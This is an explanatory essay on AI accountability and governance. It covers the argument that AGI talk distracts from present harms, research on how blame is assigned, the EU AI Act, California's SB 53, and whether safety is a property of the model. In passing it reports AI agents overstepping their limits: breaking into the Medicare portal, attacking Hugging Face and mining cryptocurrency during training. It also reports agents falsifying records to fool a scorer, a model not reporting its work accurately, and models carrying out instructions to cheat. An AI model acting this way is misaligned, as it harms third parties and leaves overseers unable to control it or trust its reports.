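Warnings about AGI often describe disasters that no court could put right, and some critics think these warnings help companies avoid answering for smaller harms. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan writes that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased algorithms into "abstract philosophical puzzles about consciousness and control". While people debate whether a future machine might eliminate humanity, he says, they aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. He also thinks the talk makes AI companies look like "indispensable intermediaries" between civilisation and its possible destroyer. People who believe the machine is coming anyway may prefer a responsible company to build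 it, and may give that company plenty of money and very little regulation.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, and he returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with money. That is a fair reading, but the episode doesn't show that such talk drew attention away from anyone, because the struggle over who ran OpenAI was very public.

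The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of large technology companies, objects to promises about AGI as much as to warnings. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can justify almost any harm by pointing to a technology that will supposedly solve everything. For example, it reports that Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are bad at cooperating on climate change and AGI has a better chance of solving it. The institute also worries about who counts as an expert. Nurses know things about patient care that engineers don't, but people who believe AGI is about to transform all work may treat nurses as bystanders to the change.

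Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a calculation that some philosophers use to rank them. Suppose one policy would certainly save 10,000 lives and another would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the second policy saves 8,000 lives on average, so the first is better. If we also count a quadrillion people who might live in the future, the second saves about a billion, which outweighs almost any present harm. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other". They are right about the calculation, but someone can worry about AGI for the sake of people who are already alive.

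These critics make two claims that can be tested separately. One is that talk of AGI leaves people less concerned about what companies are doing today. The other is that it leads people to blame the machine instead of the company when an AI system harms someone. The sociotechnical blindness that Johnson and Verdicchio describe could have either effect without the other. For example, a newspaper could cover an AI company every day and still describe each accident as the machine's own doing.

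### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues call the claim about attention the **Distraction Argument**. They assembled it from press articles, a blog post by Thorstad and the *Nature* editorial of 2023, which *Big bang, low bar* also disputes. The argument goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
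2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts people from those harms.

For each claimed effect of talk about existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but tobacco and energy executives gained such influence without talking about extinction.

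Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported". They find little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

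The tobacco comparison can also support the critics. Tobacco executives played down the dangers of their product, so an executive who plays up the dangers of his own is unusual, which is partly why O'Sullivan is suspicious. Swoboda and colleagues reply that playing up the dangers would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters and politicians usually want more regulation.

Neither side has much evidence about what would have happened without talk of AGI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, while O'Sullivan points out that it imposed its most forceful duties on the developers of the largest models. Both are right about the order, but they disagree about how much attention a harm gets by being mentioned in it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that the funder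 Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This spending shows distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms, such as those in Amazon's warehouses. A funder worried about catastrophes might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs. For example, a laboratory worried about present harms might put its effort into removing bias from its training data, while one worried about extinction might think that work ineffective. Risto Uuk's affiliation matters more here than it did for the other arguments, because Müller and Spielkamp name his employer, the Future of Life Institute, among the influential organisations they criticise. Even if we accept everything in the paper, it shows only that the critics haven't proved their case, not that nobody gets distracted.

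### What people worry about after reading the headlines

Experiments can test part of the claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about harms that AI already causes, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

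People who read the headlines about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their belief that it could cause present harms such as bias and misinformation did not weaken, and in the first experiment it grew stronger by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment rated present harms as considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

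One result looks more like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, although it is the effect the critics would predict.

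These experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about laws and budgets. A participant can rate both dangers as high, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on warehouse software. The control group read no headlines, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a story about extinction pushes another off the front page, as it usually does. Years of such coverage may also affect people differently from five headlines. The main results concern warnings, so they don't show whether a minister who expects AGI to fix the climate will neglect it in the meantime. They also don't cover researchers, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that concentrating on AGI makes it harder for the field to choose effective goals.

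Since the incidents of 2026, it has also become harder to separate present harms from future ones. People who fear loss of control had warned about the kind of thing an agent did when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Australia responded with plans to make companies report such incidents, so in that case concern about what agents might do next led to more demands on companies.

### Blaming the machine

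The evidence supports the critics a little more on blame. In several experiments, researchers varied how human-like or independent a machine seemed, then asked people who was responsible for what it did. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three such studies. In one, participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. It was described to some as an unnamed algorithm and to others as "Tony", who had situational awareness, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. Participants then divided the responsibility among the AI, its management team, the programmer, the company and the government. Those who read about Tony assigned 10% to the AI, compared with 6% in the other group, and 23% to the company, compared with 29%.

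The critics would expect this, but the evidence is weak. The study had only 101 participants, and Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-tailed tests, neither difference would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The way Joo asked the question also matters, because if the shares have to add up to 100%, any extra blame for the AI must reduce someone else's share. In another of the experiments, 163 people rated each party separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film raised its rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, although that could be chance. People may therefore be willing to blame a human-like machine as well as the company, and shift blame between them only when the question forces them to.

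In some real decisions, people do have to divide blame, as when a jury divides the fault for a break-in. But an AI agent gets no share, so the other parties don't benefit just because the agent seems human.

Blame can also move from one person to another. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 and advertised it as the creation of an algorithm. A Paris art collective called Obvious had selected and printed the picture, apparently using code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Obvious kept all the money. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described a similar case to two groups, telling one that the AI was an artist's tool and the other that it was itself an artist. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had built it, and less to the artist who had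 used it.

Describing the AI as an agent moved responsibility from its operator to its developer. If people judged other AI agents in the same way, a company that advertised its product as an independent worker would attract more of the blame for accidents and its customers less, which isn't what critics of AI companies fear. The pattern was similar whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. But the two descriptions differed both in how the AI behaved and in the words used for it, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

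Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to changing only the words. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program that had recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In one version the program "made an error", while the other described it more like an instrument. They report that students assigned the company less responsibility when the program was the one acting. But the company's average ratings were almost the same, and slightly higher with the active wording (72 out of 100) than with the other (69). The reported effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for students' experience with AI. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. Both versions also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have reminded students whom to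 blame.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a larger shift, in an experiment about legal decisions with 300 participants. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the responsibility people assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the scenarios also differed in how much authority the human had and how far she could intervene, so blaming her less isn't a mistake on the ordinary view of blame that Matthias starts from.

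People generally blame humans more than machines. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner. Self-driving cars may be a partial exception. According to the same article, people often blame them more for an accident than they would blame a human driver for a similar one.

None of these studies involved an AGI, so it is hard to guess how their results would carry over. People might blame a machine more if they thought it understood what it was doing, or they might blame its makers more for having built it. Participants lose nothing by blaming Tony, whereas someone seeking compensation for a break-in has a strong reason to look for a person or company that can pay. So calling an agent "rogue" in a headline may affect readers' opinions more than it affects a lawsuit.

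### Getting a machine to cheat

AI could also weaken responsibility by changing how its users behave. Someone who would feel bad about telling a lie may not mind setting a goal that a machine can reach only by lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this by asking people to report ten die rolls. They paid one cent for each one reported, rising to six cents for each six, so people could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

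Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, about half chose the honest set. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The results were similar in a second study that let people choose whether to use the machine.

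These people probably cheated because the dial let them ask for the profit without spelling out the lie. The machine was a simple program without a name or a personality, so the cheating can't be explained by it seeming human. The 15% may exaggerate the dishonesty a little, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and someone who left the dial in the middle may not have thought of it as cheating.

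Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, for either a human or a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines for it more often than they asked humans. In another experiment, about declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare 83% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85% they wanted human agents to declare.

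The human and machine agents differed much more. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by late 2026, so current models may behave differently. But the comparison shows that human subordinates can restrain a dishonest boss by refusing instructions that a machine might carry out, much as Davidson and colleagues fear with soldiers.

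Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation with delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who could secretly hand their decisions to a language model did so about 41% of the time, yet payoffs were no lower than among people who knew they were dealing with a human.

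Köbis and colleagues measured people's behavior rather than whom anyone blamed, but their results still bear on blame because businesses often give an AI agent a goal and leave it to find the means. A manager who tells an agent to raise profits, and doesn't ask how, never has to request anything illegal. A law that punishes only intentional wrongdoing might not apply to her, though she could still be liable for negligence.

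## How do risk assessments and regulation divide the model from its deployer?

A negligence case usually starts after somebody has suffered a loss. Some AI laws impose duties before any loss occurs, and legislators have to decide which fall on the company that trains a model and which on the organisations that use it. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for each.

### The AI Act

One part of the Act covers **general-purpose AI models**, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market is its **provider**. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the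 market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Providers have further duties if their model poses **systemic risk**, which in the Act means large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. EU law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would pass that threshold after about 29 days. This can be worked out without knowing who the customers will be. But the total is only a rough guide to capability, because a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations. A provider can therefore argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though it passes the threshold, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

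Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. Article 55, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires them to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, release and use. So even the duties that depend on a model's capabilities require its provider to think about deployers.

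Deployers have their own duties when they use a **high-risk** system, a category that depends mostly on what the system is for. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if a risk appears, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters would probably have none of these duties. It would have them if it used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, even if both systems ran on the same model. If the hospital turned its letter-drafting system into a triage tool, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's heavier duties. A patient who asks a chatbot about her own letter has no deployer's duties, because the Act exempts purely personal use (Osborne Clarke,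 *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. For now, the Act requires more of the companies that make the most powerful models than of a hospital that uses one to rank its patients.

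The Act's requirements are less clear before a model is on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models that companies are still using for research, development or prototyping. But a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service can count as having placed the model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. So a company may have the full duties for such a model even if it uses the model only for its own work. If the company is only testing the model, the research exclusion may apply. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research model under test.

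### California's SB 53

MultiState (2025) points out that California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates developers instead of deployers. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training. That threshold is ten times the European figure, and the developer with 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach it. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

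The law concerns **catastrophic risk**, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the model must have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
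- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition mentions only the model's help in making a chemical weapon, not the person who makes it, who is presumably a criminal. This makes sense in a law for developers, who can test whether a model gives such help but can't know everyone who might ask for it. The definition also excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, so a developer doesn't have to treat a model as catastrophic for repeating what is in a chemistry textbook.

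SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to somebody else for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company that only uses a model itself has therefore not deployed it, although it is the deployer in the ordinary sense. The law separately requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The public gets a report on a particular model only when the developer deploys it.

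Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of critical incident involve death or injury, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified records to fool a scorer during a test of hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether a scorer counts as monitoring.

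### Sorting risks by cause

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of scientists wrote with the backing of about thirty countries, covers more kinds of harm. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* reports a similar division in an earlier edition. Malicious use includes fraud and cyberattacks, malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability, and systemic risks include damage to the labour market and to people's autonomy.

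SB 53 covers extreme cases of the first two kinds but not the third, because a slow loss of jobs or influence isn't a single incident. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the scientists, so a minister and a scientist who both want to reduce it may mean different things. The Commission's 2025 code of practice for providers lists loss of control and help with chemical weapons as systemic risks, while the scientists class the first as a malfunction and the second as malicious use.

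The three headings also don't show who should act, because developers and deployers can each reduce risks that seem to be the other's problem. A developer can make malicious use harder by training a model to refuse, and a deployer who checks the output can often catch a malfunction.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of 1,725 risks collected from 74 published lists. The researchers could classify 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. For the other 21%, the cause was unclear or lay in how people and AI interacted. The first version, in 2024, attributed 51% to AI and 34% to humans, according to MIT CSAIL. The researchers had since added 31 lists, so the narrower gap need not reflect a change in anyone's opinion of AI.

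The percentages mostly reflect how the source lists were worded. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) recorded each risk as its source presented it, "without interpretation". For example, the discharge letter left out a doubtful scan result because the developer had rewarded letters that doctors signed unchanged. This would probably count as an AI cause if a list described it as "model omits clinical information", but it would count as a human cause if the list said "developer rewards the wrong thing".

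The repository doesn't measure how likely or how serious a risk is, so the 42% figure doesn't mean that AI causes 42% of the danger. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share with training requirements and the AI share with technical standards. This division seems too neat, because they acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI together, and that many "AI risks" need a human to intervene during design or development.

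The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which counts real incidents, gives quite different results from the list of possible risks. A kind of scam may appear only once in that list but hundreds of times in the tracker. In the tracker, 51% of reported incidents were intentional, and malicious actors accounted for 57% of those reported in 2025. Most incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or similar manipulation. The repository also reports that the share attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021.

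Only 2% of the reported incidents happened before deployment. This is probably an underestimate, because fraud victims often complain in public, while an accident inside a laboratory may not become known unless the company announces it. The 2025 figures also predate the incidents of 2026.

### Capability first, then access

AI companies' own safety frameworks start with the model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the company chooses a kind of harm, such as cyberattacks, and describes in advance what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much worse. This description is a **capability threshold**. Staff then test the model, often with its usual restrictions removed to see the most it can do. If it reaches the threshold, or they can't rule out that it does, the company decides which safeguards the model needs and who may use it. The 2025 version requires safeguards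 before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the higher "Critical" level.

OpenAI took these steps publicly with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. According to Axios, the company decided to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers has the same underlying model but refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI could measure the capability without knowing who the users would be, but it needed to know something about them to decide who should get access.

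OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because of the model's behaviour rather than its capability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what work it had done. Limiting the model to trusted customers would have been a weaker answer here, because an agent can exceed a trustworthy customer's instructions too.

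Withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent all harm from it, since its developer can still run it. The developer then has to protect everyone else from its own use of the model.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think companies and governments expect too much from examining models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

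Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only remind the reader of a deadline and ask her to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer couldn't stop its model from writing such emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. A model also can't detect whether an essay question is a student's homework. Disinformation can even consist of true statements, and they cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media did fifty times as much as false ones to make people hesitate about vaccines.

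Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email services, for example, have scanned for dangerous links for decades. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and think developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They would also judge a new model by its **marginal risk**, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. They thought the openly available models of early 2024 added little risk in finding security flaws but substantial risk in making sexual images of people without their consent.

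McCarron reports in *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository* that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* found that four of its six risks "lie outside the control of model developers". McCarron takes this as a reason to keep assessing risks while people use AI, as well as during development.

In their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to more advanced AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think an organisation would normally give an AI system control over something important only after it had proved reliable at less important work. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave society depending on those companies' security.

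This argument depends on organisations being reasonably careful, so the later admission that companies had been less careful than expected weakens it more than it may seem. One of those companies was OpenAI, which knew more about its agents than any ordinary deployer could.

### When the model has the context

The phishing example depends on the model lacking information that an agent often has. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task. They didn't need to know their operator's secret purpose to avoid breaking into a stranger's servers, because almost no legitimate purpose would have justified it. Narayanan and Kapoor said from the beginning that their argument was mainly about misuse and applied less strongly to accidents.

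Even their argument about misuse gets weaker as AI does more of the work. If an agent researches the victim, writes the email, builds the false web page and collects the passwords, it has all the information it needs to recognise the fraud. A careful criminal could still divide the job among several accounts so no single agent sees all of it, but this takes him more time, and he has to do the organising himself.

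Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how people use it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. A problem is often worth fixing in the model if nearly every deployer would want the same fix. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent, and 98% remember to block its access to outside systems. The other 200 are still exposed, but a model that didn't attempt break-ins would protect them too. A model-level fix is much less useful against homework cheating, because a teacher preparing a sample answer and a pupil looking for one to copy may type the same question.

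### Before release and after it

Rules about use usually take effect when somebody starts using a product. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that many policy proposals fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. One such reality is that an AI agent can cause harm while its developer is still making it. A faulty toaster in a laboratory endangers the people there, but an agent in training can affect people elsewhere if it has an internet connection. ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training, when it had no customers, so rules for customers could not have prevented it.

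This is also a matter of context, since the developer chose the network settings, and Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the developer as the deployer here. But that means somebody has to examine the model and its surroundings before release, while capability tests are still under way.

The other difficulty is that a developer can lose control of a model after release. A developer that offers a model through its own website can watch for misuse, close accounts or switch the model off. But once it publishes the model's **weights**, the numbers that training produced, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere, and nobody can recall the copies.

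Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability that its testers missed, and that criminals who found it would do $10 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and needs a month to notice and respond, the expected damage is $500,000. If the developer has instead published the weights and other people need three years to build defences, the expected damage is $18 million, which is 36 times as much for the same chance of a mistake.

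Marginal risk is still a sensible test, because another model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already free to download. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers study the model and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. The case for caution is strongest for the first model with a given dangerous ability. The finding that most catastrophic risks lie outside developers' control holds most strongly after release, which is a reason to impose some duties before release.

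### Who would have to do what

The same people have different duties under the two views. The left-hand column lists what someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from capabilities would ask for, and the right-hand column mostly follows Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Who | If the danger is mainly in the model | If the danger is mainly in its use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test for dangerous abilities and habits during training, keep the weights secure, and withhold or restrict models that fail | Accept some of the cost of misuse, and publish what it knows about how people misuse the model |
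| Company that hosts the model | Check who gets access to the most dangerous abilities | Look for misuse, close accounts and report what it finds |
| Deployer | Keep to the developer's restrictions | Choose suitable tasks, limit what an agent can reach, and have someone able to stop it |
| Email services, banks and other likely targets | Little beyond normal security | Strengthen their defences before attackers get better tools |
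| Governments and outside testers | Examine models before release and during internal use | Find out what attackers can do with AI, and warn the people who need to defend themselves |

A government could impose nearly all the measures in both columns, and the AI Act combines some from each. The views conflict mainly over publishing model weights and where to spend limited money and inspectors' time.

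Each view also has a drawback that its supporters can easily overlook. Small developers may not be able to afford thorough model testing, which is one reason SB 53 puts most of its duties on large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, since people now have to doubt every photograph and video. They think developers have a moral duty to help with this burden, because they profit from the good uses, but that the law has no way to make them do so.

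They also doubt that developers are the right people to test for misuse. If a developer found that its model was good at hacking and couldn't prevent this, it would have to admit to knowingly releasing a hacking tool, so it has a reason not to find out. They therefore want outsiders to lead such tests, and most people who worry about capabilities would probably agree.

Another principle is to assign each duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. An email service that already scans billions of messages may be able to stop phishing more cheaply than a developer can, but only the developer can stop an agent from escaping during the developer's own tests. If the weights are public, there may be no host to watch for misuse, which leaves more of the work of stopping phishing to the people who receive the emails.
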